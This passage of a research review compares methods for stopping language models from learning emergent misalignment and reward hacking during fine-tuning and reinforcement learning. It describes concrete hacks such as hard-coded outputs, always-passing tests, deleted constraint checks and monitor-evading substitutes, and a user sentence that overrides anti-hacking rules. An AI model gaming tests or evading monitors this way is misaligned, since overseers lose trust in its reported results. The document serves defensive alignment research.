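| Drake and Eberstadt, 32B, insecure code (average of three seeds) | During fine-tuning | 5.1% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
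| Drake and Eberstadt, 32B, medical advice | While answering | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |

Nadaf suggests that the gap may arise because a trained model also expresses its misalignment through other routes, or because the operation is weaker when applied only after training. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

Late projection can do better than 36%. When Drake and Eberstadt projected at every layer instead of one band, misalignment fell to 3.1%, although the answers also became less coherent. As described earlier, projecting a direction from one misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B out of another also removed more than three-quarters of the misalignment.

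The source of the direction also seems to matter. Drake and Eberstadt built a second persona vector from the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by asking it to answer as an evil character and as an ethical one. Adding this vector to the original model made up to 11.5% of its answers misaligned. But removing it from the model trained on medical advice left 27.3% of answers misaligned, compared with 21.0% without projection. Removing the direction found in the misaligned model itself reduced the rate to 10.1% in the same test. Fine-tuning may have moved the behaviour partly onto directions that the original model did not use for it. A direction found in advance could then be a good target during training but a poor one afterwards, which would fit Nadaf's results.

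### Capping a hacking direction in a finished agent

None of these experiments involves reward hacking. The closest comparison is Meek and colleagues' work on capping, which they tested on Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent. They used 30 tasks from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems whose tests are deliberately corrupted so that a correct solution fails. The agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. The model had previously hacked on ten of the tasks. They ran each task twice, for 60 rollouts of up to 120 turns each.

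To find the direction, Meek and colleagues used 24 earlier rollouts that ended in a hack. They contrasted passages in which the model was hacking with passages in which it explicitly declined to. They then capped the activation along this direction at layer 35, for every token of the model's reasoning:

h' = h − max(0, v·h − τ)v,

where τ is the threshold. A lower threshold changes more tokens and changes them more strongly. To check for lost ability, they also ran the agent on the original problems, with correct tests.

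| Intervention | Hacks | Honest submissions | Original problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Written specification | 2% | 78% | 77% |

For the last row, Meek and colleagues added a list of principles against reward hacking to the system prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals, and hacking fell to 2%. With 60 rollouts, 2% is one hack and 3% is two, so this test is too small to show whether the specification or the stronger caps worked better. The differences in problems solved are also too small to mean much.

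The capping result is also harder to interpret because the passages in which the model declined to hack tended to come just before it submitted its work. The direction therefore partly represents whether the model is ready to finish. Pushing against it makes the model more likely to reject a hack, but also to stop and submit a failing solution. That is the right thing to do when a task is impossible, but it could mean giving up early on one that is hard but possible. The solve rates show no clear sign of this.

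Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile. They undid most of the specification's benefit by adding one sentence to the user's message, which said that the only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule preventing this did not apply. But they did not give the capped agent the same instruction, so the claim that capping is more robust remains untested. Capping-style interventions also depend on the setting. On a set of everyday writing tasks that invite reward hacking, the team had to choose new intervention strengths, and steering against the original direction reduced hacking only from 42% to 28%.

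### What projection during training adds

For a developer who controls how a model runs, a written specification is the obvious first choice, and a cap is a reasonable second. Both are quick to test and easy to reverse, and there is direct evidence that they reduce reward hacking. Nadaf, and Drake and Eberstadt, tested whether projection during training reduces emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

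The clearest practical advantage of projection during training is that the protection is in the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the system prompt or switch off the cap, but a model that never learned the behaviour needs neither. They could still retrain it. The larger effect in Nadaf's experiment also suggests that preventing a disposition from forming is easier than suppressing every way it can later appear.

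Timing could matter even more in reinforcement learning. A model learns little about programming from a rollout in which it gets the reward by rewriting the tests. A cap applied after training might stop the hacks, but it would not give the model the programming practice it missed. An intervention during training might lead the model to practise honest solutions instead, provided that it can find some.

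Simpler methods can also work during training. Drake and Eberstadt tested inoculation, which adds a sentence to the training examples that gives an innocent reason for the bad behaviour. In their test, the sentence presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. None of 800 answers was misaligned in any of three seeds, a better result than projection achieved with the same model and data. Nadaf reports that Casademunt and colleagues found that adding 100 good examples to the training data worked as well as their own method. Projection is therefore most useful when developers cannot change the data or do not know which examples to change. This is often the case in reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own examples and a hack may go unnoticed.

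## Penalising or steering along a direction instead of deleting it

Projection forces a model's activation along a direction to zero. Steering and penalties are softer operations that leave the direction in place. Steering adds a fixed amount of the direction to the activations during training, while a penalty raises the loss when the activations move along it, without changing them directly. Both aim to stop the model from learning an unwanted trait, but they change the incentives of training in different ways. Steering with the wrong sign can strengthen the trait.

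### A toy model

Suppose that one number, a, measures how far fine-tuning has shifted a model towards a misaligned persona. It starts at 0, and the training examples are easiest to predict when the persona coordinate is 2. Steering adds s to the coordinate during training but not afterwards, so the loss is

(a + s − 2)².

Without steering, training moves a to 2. With s = +2, the coordinate already fits the examples, so the gradient is zero and a stays at 0. Removing the steering then returns the model to where it began. With s = −1, training also has to offset the steering, so a rises to 3, and the finished model is more misaligned than it would have been without steering.

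Under projection, later layers receive 0 whatever the value of a, so the loss stays at (0 − 2)² = 4. No gradient reaches a, so it stays at 0, but the model still predicts the examples badly. A penalty instead adds λ × max(0, a)² to the loss, where λ sets its strength. The total loss is then lowest at a = 2/(1 + λ), which is 0.2 when λ = 9.

| Operation during training | Learned value of a | Remaining loss on the examples |
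|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Steering towards the persona (s = +2) | 0 | 0 |
| Steering away from the persona (s = −1) | 3 | 0 |
| Projection | 0 | 4 |
| Penalty (λ = 9) | 0.2 | 3.24 |

The remaining loss matters because a real network usually has several ways to fit its examples. Suppose a second coordinate, b, affects the loss in the same way as a, so that the loss is (a + b + s − 2)². Under projection or a penalty on a, training can raise b to 2 and bring the loss to zero. Steering with s = +2 makes the loss zero from the start, so neither coordinate moves. Projection and penalties therefore block only one way of learning the unwanted trait, while steering towards the trait removes the pressure to learn it.

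Steering also stops the model from learning anything useful that the examples would have taught through the same coordinate. The strength has to be about right too, since s = +3 would drive a to −1.

### Steering towards the trait, and away from it

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced steering towards an unwanted trait in 2025, under the name preventative steering. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested it with an "evil" persona vector. They computed it as a difference of means between the original model's answers under an evil system prompt and under a helpful one, keeping only answers that a judge model confirmed as evil or good. During fine-tuning they then added the vector at one layer:

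h' = h + αe,

where e is the persona vector for that layer and α is the steering strength. They used α = 5 while training a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful medical advice. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 19.8% to 0.2%.

Drake and Eberstadt steered the other way, pushing activations away from the persona direction throughout fine-tuning. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on another set of bad medical advice. The steering raised misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds, while a random direction of the same size gave between 15.5% and 19.4%. In Qwen2.5-32B, steering away raised misalignment from 19.2% to 28.4%, while random directions lowered it to 12.0%.

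The toy model predicts both results, because the weights learn less of the trait when it is added and more when it is subtracted. It also predicts that the weights compensate more when the trait is subtracted more strongly. In one of the 7B seeds, misalignment rose from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% at a moderate strength and 51.2% at double that strength. The toy model doesn't explain why random directions reduced misalignment. They may have made the training less effective.

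Drake and Eberstadt conclude more broadly that removing a direction works with some training data and backfires with other data. They apply their shortcut explanation only to covert data such as insecure code, which contains no statement of harmful intent. For bad medical advice, which is overtly harmful, they think the persona is part of a larger solution that training rebuilds when something opposes it.

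However, their two experiments differ in more than the data. On insecure code they projected the direction out while training an adapter, whereas on medical advice they steered away from it while updating all the weights. Nadaf attributes the reversal to steering, because subtracting the direction makes the persona coordinate negative and gives the optimiser something to compensate for, which projection does not do. Nadaf's own results favour this explanation, since projection eliminated misalignment from risky financial advice and extreme sports advice, both of which Drake and Eberstadt class as overt. Nadaf trained adapters, though, so full fine-tuning could still be part of the cause. Projecting the direction out during full fine-tuning on medical advice would separate the effect of steering from that of full fine-tuning.

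Drake and Eberstadt also added the persona direction while fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Misalignment was 0.50% both with and without the steering. They take this as evidence that pushing a model along a direction during training cannot install broad misalignment. But the toy model gives no reason to expect it to, because the steering supplies the trait, so the weights don't need to. The experiment also couldn't show a preventive effect, since full fine-tuning on this data produced almost no misalignment to prevent.

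### A one-sided penalty on selected latents

The obvious penalty is one on movement along the trait direction itself. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues tried this and that it failed, because training represented the trait along other directions, much as b replaces a in the toy model. *BLOCK-EM* spreads the penalty over the 20 SAE latents that its steering tests had linked to misalignment. Its loss is

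L_total = L_SFT + λ × L_block,

where L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and

L_block = average over answer tokens of [ Σ over K⁺ of max(0, z − z_base)² + Σ over K⁻ of max(0, z_base − z)² ].

K⁺ contains the latents that became more active in the misaligned model, and K⁻ those that became less active. For each latent, z is its activation in the model under training, and z_base is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model given the same text. The SAE is also frozen, so each latent keeps its definition throughout training.

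For example, suppose a K⁺ latent has an activation of 0.5 in the frozen model. If it rises to 0.8 in the trained model, it adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the penalty. If it falls to 0.3, it adds nothing. For a K⁻ latent with the same starting activation, a rise to 0.8 adds nothing and a fall to 0.3 adds 0.2² = 0.04.

The penalty is one-sided because only one direction of change in a latent is associated with misalignment. Changes in the other direction aren't penalised, which leaves the model more freedom to learn the task. Comparison with the frozen copy also lets the trained model keep activations that the original model already had. If the original activates a "villain" latent on a villain's dialogue, the trained model can activate it just as strongly without penalty. Projection would delete that activation along with any new misuse of the latent.

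When *BLOCK-EM* shuffled the latents between K⁺ and K⁻, the penalty suppressed misalignment much less. Constraining only one group also worked less well than constraining both.

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a LoRA adapter for one pass through 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. Two judge models scored answers to 29 prompts that were not used to choose the latents. Averaged over three seeds, 40% of answers were misaligned without the penalty, compared with 21% at λ = 10³ and 2.8% at λ = 10⁵, though the strongest penalty also made more answers incoherent. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, so the effect depends on which latents are penalised.

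In *BLOCK-EM*, misalignment fell as the number of penalised latents grew from 1 to 20, with a sharp drop at about 13. The three latents added between 10 and 13 had little effect when penalised alone, so the drop seems to depend on penalising enough latents together. This is further evidence that targeting a single direction is often too narrow.

The penalty applies at layer 20 of 32, and its gradient reaches only the weights up to that layer. Only the fine-tuning loss trains layers 21 to 32, so they could learn to produce bad answers from activations that satisfy the penalty. Freezing these later layers prevented this. Misalignment then fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its level without the penalty. Moving the penalty to the last layer worked much less well, although the SAE used there came from a different version of the model.

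Finding the latents requires a misaligned model, so the method would be of little use to a developer who had to repeat the search for every dataset. *BLOCK-EM* therefore reused the latents from financial advice while fine-tuning on six other domains, including health advice and vulnerable code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Latents found with health advice also worked on financial advice. The full procedure, with new latents for each model, also substantially reduced misalignment in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

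The transfer is impressive, but the domains are similar. Each dataset trains the model to give bad answers to ordinary requests, and most consist of bad advice. A model that rewrites its tests for reward may rely on different latents. The results also come from a single pass through the data, and misalignment returned when training continued.

### Methods that need no direction

Several simpler methods also restrain fine-tuning, and a direction is worth finding only if it improves on them. The most familiar is KL regularisation, which adds a penalty for changing the model's outputs:

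L = L_SFT + λ × D_KL.

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the trained model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's. It does not distinguish between changes that make the model malicious and changes that teach it a new skill.

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt instead of steering activations. Kaczér and colleagues replaced the system prompt during fine-tuning with one that calls the model an evil, malicious assistant. As with preventative steering, the idea is that the prompt already accounts for the bad answers, so training puts less pressure on the weights to change the model's default character.

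They compared these methods on four datasets of subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security. They also tried penalising the distance between the trained and original models' activations, without singling out any direction, and mixing in 5% benign examples. They chose benign examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the original model did, then filtered out refusals. The averages below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with one run per dataset.

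| Method | Broad misalignment | Misalignment in the trained domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL regularisation | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Penalty on all activation changes | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Selected benign examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

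The second column of results measures whether the model still learned the narrow behaviour in its training data. A high figure is good, because the aim is to stop that behaviour from spreading without blocking what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

Preventative steering gave the lowest broad misalignment, but its effect on the narrow behaviour varied widely. With steering during training, the model learned to write insecure code about as often as without it (51.3% against 51.6%), while bad legal answers fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. Based on the toy model, a possible reason is that giving bad legal advice may be largely a matter of adopting the persona, which the steering already supplies, while writing insecure code requires a separate habit. The projection experiments followed the same pattern. Drake and Eberstadt's model still wrote insecure code, while Nadaf's stopped giving bad financial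 advice.

The penalty on all activation changes had no effect on average, while *BLOCK-EM* succeeded. This suggests that a penalty on activations has to target the right features. But the two experiments used different models and datasets, and a stronger general penalty might have had more effect.

KL regularisation worked well against broad misalignment but could block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra problems in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%, depending on the swap, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty left it at 1% or below. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without. The penalty therefore seems to do the most harm when a task contradicts what the model already does. Preventative steering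 did not noticeably reduce performance on either task.

Drake and Eberstadt eliminated misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B with inoculation prompting, although the method appears weak in the table. Kaczér and colleagues also found it more effective at 32B than at 7B. The prompt's wording may also matter, since Drake and Eberstadt's sentence about a requested security exercise fits insecure code more closely than a general instruction to be evil.

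On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *BLOCK-EM* compared its latent penalty with KL regularisation, inoculation prompting, preventative steering and steering after training. It varied the strength of each method and plotted the reduction in misalignment against how well the model kept the trained behaviour, averaged over six domains. The latent penalty gave the best trade-off. Kaczér and colleagues found that their own selection of benign examples worked best overall in their comparison, but *BLOCK-EM* did not test that method. Neither result shows which of the two methods is better.

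For supervised fine-tuning, adding selected benign examples is probably the easier method to try first. It preserves the narrow behaviour and requires no access to activations during training, although choosing the examples requires some misaligned models. The latent penalty makes more sense when a developer already has suitable latents or cannot add data.

### Steering under reinforcement learning

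Kaczér and colleagues also ran a small test with GRPO, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They measured accuracy on 100 held-out problems, averaged over three seeds. The task did not reward misbehaviour, so the test shows only whether each method interferes with ordinary learning.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| GRPO | 91% |
| GRPO with KL regularisation | 88% |
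| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 91% |
| GRPO with preventative steering, α = 1 | 66% |
| GRPO with preventative steering, α = 5 | 38% |

Preventative steering prevented all improvement at the lower strength and made the model much worse at the higher one, which had worked well in supervised fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the steered model wrote poor rollouts, leaving it little good work to learn from.

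The toy model assumes that the examples require a fixed amount of the trait, which steering can supply, but a reward sets no such amount. If steering were used to prevent reward hacking, adding a hacking direction might make the model hack more, and GRPO would reinforce each hack that scored above its group's average. A one-sided penalty avoids this problem because it adds nothing to the activations. But a successful hack would still earn its full reward, so the penalty would have to outweigh the advantage that GRPO assigns to the hack.

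## Projecting gradients, and routing them into removable weights

A penalty on activations competes with the reward in determining each weight update, whereas gradient projection edits the update after it has been computed from the reward. Researchers have tried two opposite versions of projection. One removes a known bad direction from every update, but it fails if the model can learn the behaviour along a direction nobody identified. The other keeps only the part of each update that lies in a trusted subspace, made up of a few directions known to be useful. This can block hacks nobody foresaw, but it can also prevent the model from learning useful skills that need other directions. Gradient routing keeps all updates during training but sends suspicious ones into added weights, which developers delete afterwards.

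### What removal guarantees

Let W be a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, G the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and η the learning rate. With P = I − vvᵀ, the projected update is

ΔW = −ηPG.

Since v is a unit vector, vᵀP = vᵀ − (vᵀv)vᵀ = 0, and so vᵀΔW = 0. For any input x,

v·(W + ΔW)x = v·Wx.

The update therefore doesn't change how much the matrix writes along v for a given input. The same holds for a LoRA adapter, which adds a product of two small matrices, BA. The columns of B determine which directions the adapter can write to. Since B normally starts at zero, projecting every update to B keeps the adapter from writing along v.

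The guarantee covers only one matrix. Training also changes earlier layers, which can change x, so W may write more along v even though its own response to v is unchanged. Matrices without the projection can write along v directly, and later layers can learn to respond more strongly to whatever the model already writes along v. A layer can also write along another direction that a later layer converts into v, even if training doesn't change that later layer. Activation projection removes the component along v whatever its source, at least at the layers where it applies.

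Adam can weaken even the narrow guarantee. In the earlier example with v = (0.6, 0.8), projection left a gradient of (−0.32, 0.24). On its first step, Adam divides each coordinate by its absolute value, which turns this into (−1, 1). The dot product with v is now 0.2, so about 14% of the update's length lies along the direction the projection removed. Projecting the update after Adam's rescaling would avoid the problem.

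### Removing the persona subspace from the gradient

Nadaf tested gradient filtering in supervised fine-tuning on risky financial advice, using the persona subspace whose deletion from the activations had prevented misalignment. The subspace had up to 12 dimensions once he combined the three layers. He trained LoRA adapters only on the matrices that write to the residual stream, the output matrices of attention and the MLP. At every step, he filtered the gradient of each adapter's B matrix. One version removed the part of the gradient inside the subspace, and another kept only that part. Each version had two seeds and 1,400 scored answers.

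| Update to the writing matrices | Misaligned answers | Trained behaviour retained |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona part removed | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Only the persona part kept | 11.5% | 50.7% |

Removing the persona part changed nothing. Nadaf's explanation is that many parts of the model read from the persona subspace, but the weight changes that produce misalignment mostly point in other directions. In three misaligned models that others had published, the persona part made up only about 0.3% of the weight change. A random 12-dimensional subspace would hold about 0.2%, so the filter had almost nothing to remove.

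This fits the derivation above. An adapter in an early layer can write along an unfiltered direction, and the original weights of a later layer can turn the result into persona activity. The activation projection would remove that activity, but the gradient filter would not.

However, the two experiments also differed in which matrices they trained. In the activation experiment, Nadaf put adapters on seven types of matrix, including those that read from the residual stream. The gradient experiment used only the two types that write to the residual stream. Each result is sound against its own control, but attributing the difference entirely to activations versus gradients would require repeating the activation projection while training only those two types.

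### Taking the directions from weight changes

If misalignment is written along directions other than the ones the model reads, the obvious next step is to find those directions in the weights. Nadaf built what he calls a write core from the three published models. For each model he collected the directions along which its adapters wrote in layers 12 to 35 and kept the four strongest. He then combined the three sets and kept the eight strongest shared directions. A new fine-tuning run then used the filter

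∇B ← (I − ρCCᵀ)∇B,

where the columns of C are the eight directions and ρ sets the strength. At ρ = 1, the only strength he ran, this is full removal.

In one respect, the write core was a much better target than the persona subspace, because ordinary fine-tuning placed 17.1% of the adapters' squared length in its eight dimensions, about a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance. With the filter, the share fell to 0.08%, so Adam's rescaling reintroduced very little of what the filter had removed.

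The effect on misalignment was small. Nadaf measured it mainly with a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length, averaged over 195 test items. The filter lowered the margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace of the same size. The result is borderline significant (p = 0.033 or 0.052, depending on whether related test items count separately) and comes from one seed. The average margin was −79.4 in the original model and −34.6 after ordinary fine-tuning, so the filter undid only about 1% of the rise. Misaligned answers fell from 22.6% to 20.9%, but there is no score for the random subspace. The filter also badly weakened the model's ability to write as a villain on request.

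The choice of subspace seems to matter, since the write core had more effect than a random subspace. But blocking the directions that held a sixth of the update left nearly all the misalignment in place. The method also needs misaligned models to start from.

### Keeping only a trusted subspace

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and tested it on actual reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The proxy reward counted answers that used the loophole, while the true reward came from problems without it.

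As a diagnosis, they first computed the singular value decomposition (SVD) of ΔW, each weight matrix's total change since the start of training. An SVD splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction, an output direction u and a strength σ. They then compared the output direction of the strongest part at step 20 with the one at step 80. In a run without hacking, the average similarity was about 0.8. In a run with hacking, it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1, so the main direction of the update had changed more. A model that learns any new behaviour midway might show the same change, so this does not establish that the change causes hacking.

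Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment, tries to prevent the turn. It first runs a few steps of supervised fine-tuning on clean data and takes the SVD of the resulting weight changes. The K strongest output directions, as the columns of U, become the trusted subspace. During reinforcement learning, each gradient G becomes

G' = UΛUᵀG,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix with entries αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K). Suppose K = 2 and the strengths are 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A gradient column with components of 2 along u₁ and 4 along u₂ would keep 1.5 and 1, and lose everything outside the two directions. The formula is thus a projection that also favours the directions clean training used most.

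Deng and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation. The last two methods favour flat optima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the score.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
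| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted subspace, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted subspace, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted subspace, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The difference after two epochs (two passes through the data) is very large, but the method may only delay hacking. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. With K = 1, the model did not reach that level in 400 steps, but with larger subspaces (K = 5 or 10) it stayed free of hacking only until about step 200. If the reported batch settings count individual rollouts, they imply about 95 steps per epoch. The two-epoch scores would then come from around step 190, just before the larger subspaces began to fail.

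A simpler explanation is that any tight restriction on learning would delay the hack. Deng and colleagues report no run with a random subspace of equal rank, so their results cannot rule this out. The order of the delays also fits this explanation, since the smallest subspace delayed the hack longest. Nadaf's table above fits it too, although his experiment used supervised fine-tuning. Misalignment fell by more than half even when he confined updates to the persona subspace, supposedly the worst directions to keep.

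However, with K = 10 the model's peak true reward was higher than any baseline's, which would be surprising if the restriction had only slowed learning. But the trusted subspace also carries information from clean examples, so a fair baseline would use those examples too. Comparisons with a random subspace and one taken from clean training on an unrelated task would show how much the choice of directions contributes. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. It is the most promising result so far for gradient projection against reward hacking, but it is not well controlled.

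### Limiting the gradient's size

Gradient regularisation ignores direction. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the objective to

maximise J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the expected proxy reward, ‖∇J‖ is the length of its gradient and γ sets the strength. This steers training towards flat regions, in which the reward changes little when the weights do. Their argument assumes that the true reward is similar for similar answers. If a proxy scores two nearly identical answers very differently, at least one of the scores must then be wrong, so a sharp peak in the proxy is a warning sign.

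Gradient regularisation works well when the hack depends on quirks of a judge. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with a small language model as the judge. Without regularisation, the models learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and HTML tags, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with a true accuracy of 1.9%, compared with 55.5% under a KL penalty and 67.8% under gradient regularisation. Gradient regularisation added little to training time, because generating the answers took far longer than computing the updates.

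In Deng and colleagues' experiment it only slowed the collapse. One possible reason, which Ackermann and colleagues warn about, is that a proxy may have a flat maximum that is still wrong. A loophole that reliably gives reward however the model words its answer could easily be such a maximum. An empty run_tests() would be another, since small changes to the surrounding code do not affect the reward. For hacks like these, the direction of the update probably matters more than its size.

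### Learning the hack in weights that can be deleted

With all the methods so far, the reward still favours the hack while the intervention obstructs it. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this conflict by letting the model learn the hack and collect the reward. It directs as much of that learning as possible into a part of the model that developers later remove.

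Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted the idea to reinforcement learning under the name GRAFT. They freeze the original model and add two sets of neurons to every MLP, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model generates rollouts with both adapters switched on.
2. A monitor flags the rollouts it recognises as hacks. Every rollout keeps its full reward.
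3. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, at double strength. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters.
4. Some additional "anchor" rollouts, usually from a different environment without the loophole, use and update only the retain adapter.

After training, developers delete the forget adapter. The anchor rollouts prepare the model for working without it.

GRAFT needed two changes to ordinary GRPO training. First, it leaves flagged rollouts out of the group average when it computes advantages. Otherwise, a group full of rewarded hacks would raise the average, and the retain adapter would learn to avoid honest answers that scored below it. Second, it estimates the gradient's usual size for Adam as if no routing had taken place, because Adam would otherwise take larger steps to compensate when routing blocks part of the retain adapter's gradient.

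The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game. The model must combine a list of numbers into a target value, then return a solution function and a function that tests it. It earns the reward if its solution passes its own test. It can cheat by returning a test that always passes, by deleting the check that each number appears once, or by replacing the problem with an easier one. The monitor caught every always-passing test and none of the other hacks. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand had raised the hacking rate to 4.7% so that the model would discover the hacks consistently.

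Without intervention, the model used always-passing tests in most rollouts. When Ward and colleagues subtracted reward for flagged rollouts, it stopped using them but instead deleted the constraint check in about 26% of rollouts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacks. With GRAFT, always-passing tests appeared in up to 38% of rollouts while both adapters were on, and deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to nearly zero. After the deletion, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model on a version of the game that allows no cheating.

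In a control without routing, Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one. The model still hacked in about 22% of rollouts, which shows that routing was necessary. They also tried preventative steering, with a vector computed from hacking and non-hacking rollouts. It reduced hacking without eliminating it and left the model worse at the game than GRAFT did. Steering towards a hacking direction during reinforcement learning can therefore help, despite its poor record on ordinary mathematics training, but routing worked better here.

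Smaller experiments covered cases where the model kept producing hacks that the monitor could not detect. In one, SmolLM2-135M answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a bonus for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor missed only "indeed", so a penalty taught the model to use that word constantly. Across six such environments, GRAFT left less hacking than any other method the team tried, but it often did worse on the intended task than a reward penalty. Without the anchor rollouts, task performance fell almost to zero in two environments.

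Ward and colleagues also ran a supervised version on Qwen3-32B, using example trajectories from terminal coding tasks. Half of the trajectories contained reward hacking, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt explicitly asked for hacks, the resulting model produced none on 99 test tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked on about 30% of them, and one trained with two adapters but no routing hacked on about 80%. Without that prompt, models trained with most of the methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary use. The researchers ran only one seed per method.

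### Absorption, and other reasons routing might work

Unflagged hacks update both adapters, yet the retain adapter doesn't learn them. The usual explanation is absorption. Once the forget adapter has features for recognising and carrying out hacks, further updates mostly strengthen those features and do little to build similar ones in the retain adapter.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the tendency to hack is

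h = p·f + q·r,

where p and q measure how strongly the forget and retain adapters already detect an opportunity to hack, and f and r are the weights that turn detection into action. An update that raises h changes f in proportion to p and r in proportion to q. The two adapters' contributions to h therefore grow in the ratio p² to q². With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the forget adapter takes up 81 times as much of the new behaviour as the retain adapter. A modest head start from the flagged hacks could be enough.

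Ward and colleagues call their own evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory runs, the gradients did not separate strongly between the adapters, as earlier work on gradient routing had reported. They suggest two other mechanisms. In the first, which resembles inoculation, the forget adapter already makes a hack likely under the full model, so the hack produces only a small update. In the second, a model that already earns the reward with a detectable hack gains little more reward by finding an undetectable one.

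That last mechanism probably explains much of the Qwen3-8B result, because the undetectable hacks never became common during training. It would not protect against an undetectable hack that was easier to find or earned more reward. The toy environments are better evidence for that case, because the model kept producing undetectable hacks in some of them and GRAFT still suppressed those hacks. However, these environments involve a very small model and simple word choices.

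Routing can also fail if the full model comes to hack in every rollout, because it then produces no honest answers for the retain adapter to learn from. Since unflagged rollouts train both adapters, the forget adapter may pick up useful skills, which disappear when developers delete it. What the forget adapter learns from detected hacks may also not generalize to undetected ones.

### Routing by direction

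GRAFT relies on a monitor to choose which rollouts to route. An internal direction could choose them without labels, but in the run_tests() environment the hacking vectors were too imprecise to sort rollouts reliably. A follow-up experiment on Qwen3-4B therefore did not sort rollouts and used the vector only to set the adapters' starting weights.

One half of a LoRA adapter started from a difference-of-means direction for hacking, and the other half from its opposite, in the hope that absorption would draw the hack into the half that already pointed towards it. This time the model wrote all its own rollouts, with no ready-made hacks. After 30 steps of reinforcement learning, the full model hacked in 52.9% of its answers. Resetting the hacking half to its starting weights reduced this to 19.5%, and the model solved 17.2% of the problems.

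The control weakens this result. When the signs were reversed, so that the half pointing towards hacking was kept, the final model hacked in 22% of answers and solved 15%. If the direction had routed the hack into one half, keeping that half should have left far more hacking. Most of the improvement may therefore come from undoing half of the adapter's training, regardless of which half. The evaluation used only 32 held-out problems, so the gap between 19.5% and 22% could easily be chance.

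Another proposal would split every update by direction instead of sorting whole rollouts. Developers would first identify a subspace linked to changes in the model's persona, or to reward hacking in particular. With U as its basis, each update would go to two places:

ΔW_main = −η(I − UUᵀ)G
ΔW_LoRA = −ηUUᵀG.

The main weights would receive only the part of each update perpendicular to the subspace, and a large LoRA adapter would receive the rest. The two parts add up to the ordinary update, −ηG, so the model could learn whatever the reward reinforces during training. Developers could watch how fast the adapter grows and which training environments make it grow. If it grew too much, they could stop, fix those environments and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or they could finish training and discard the adapter.

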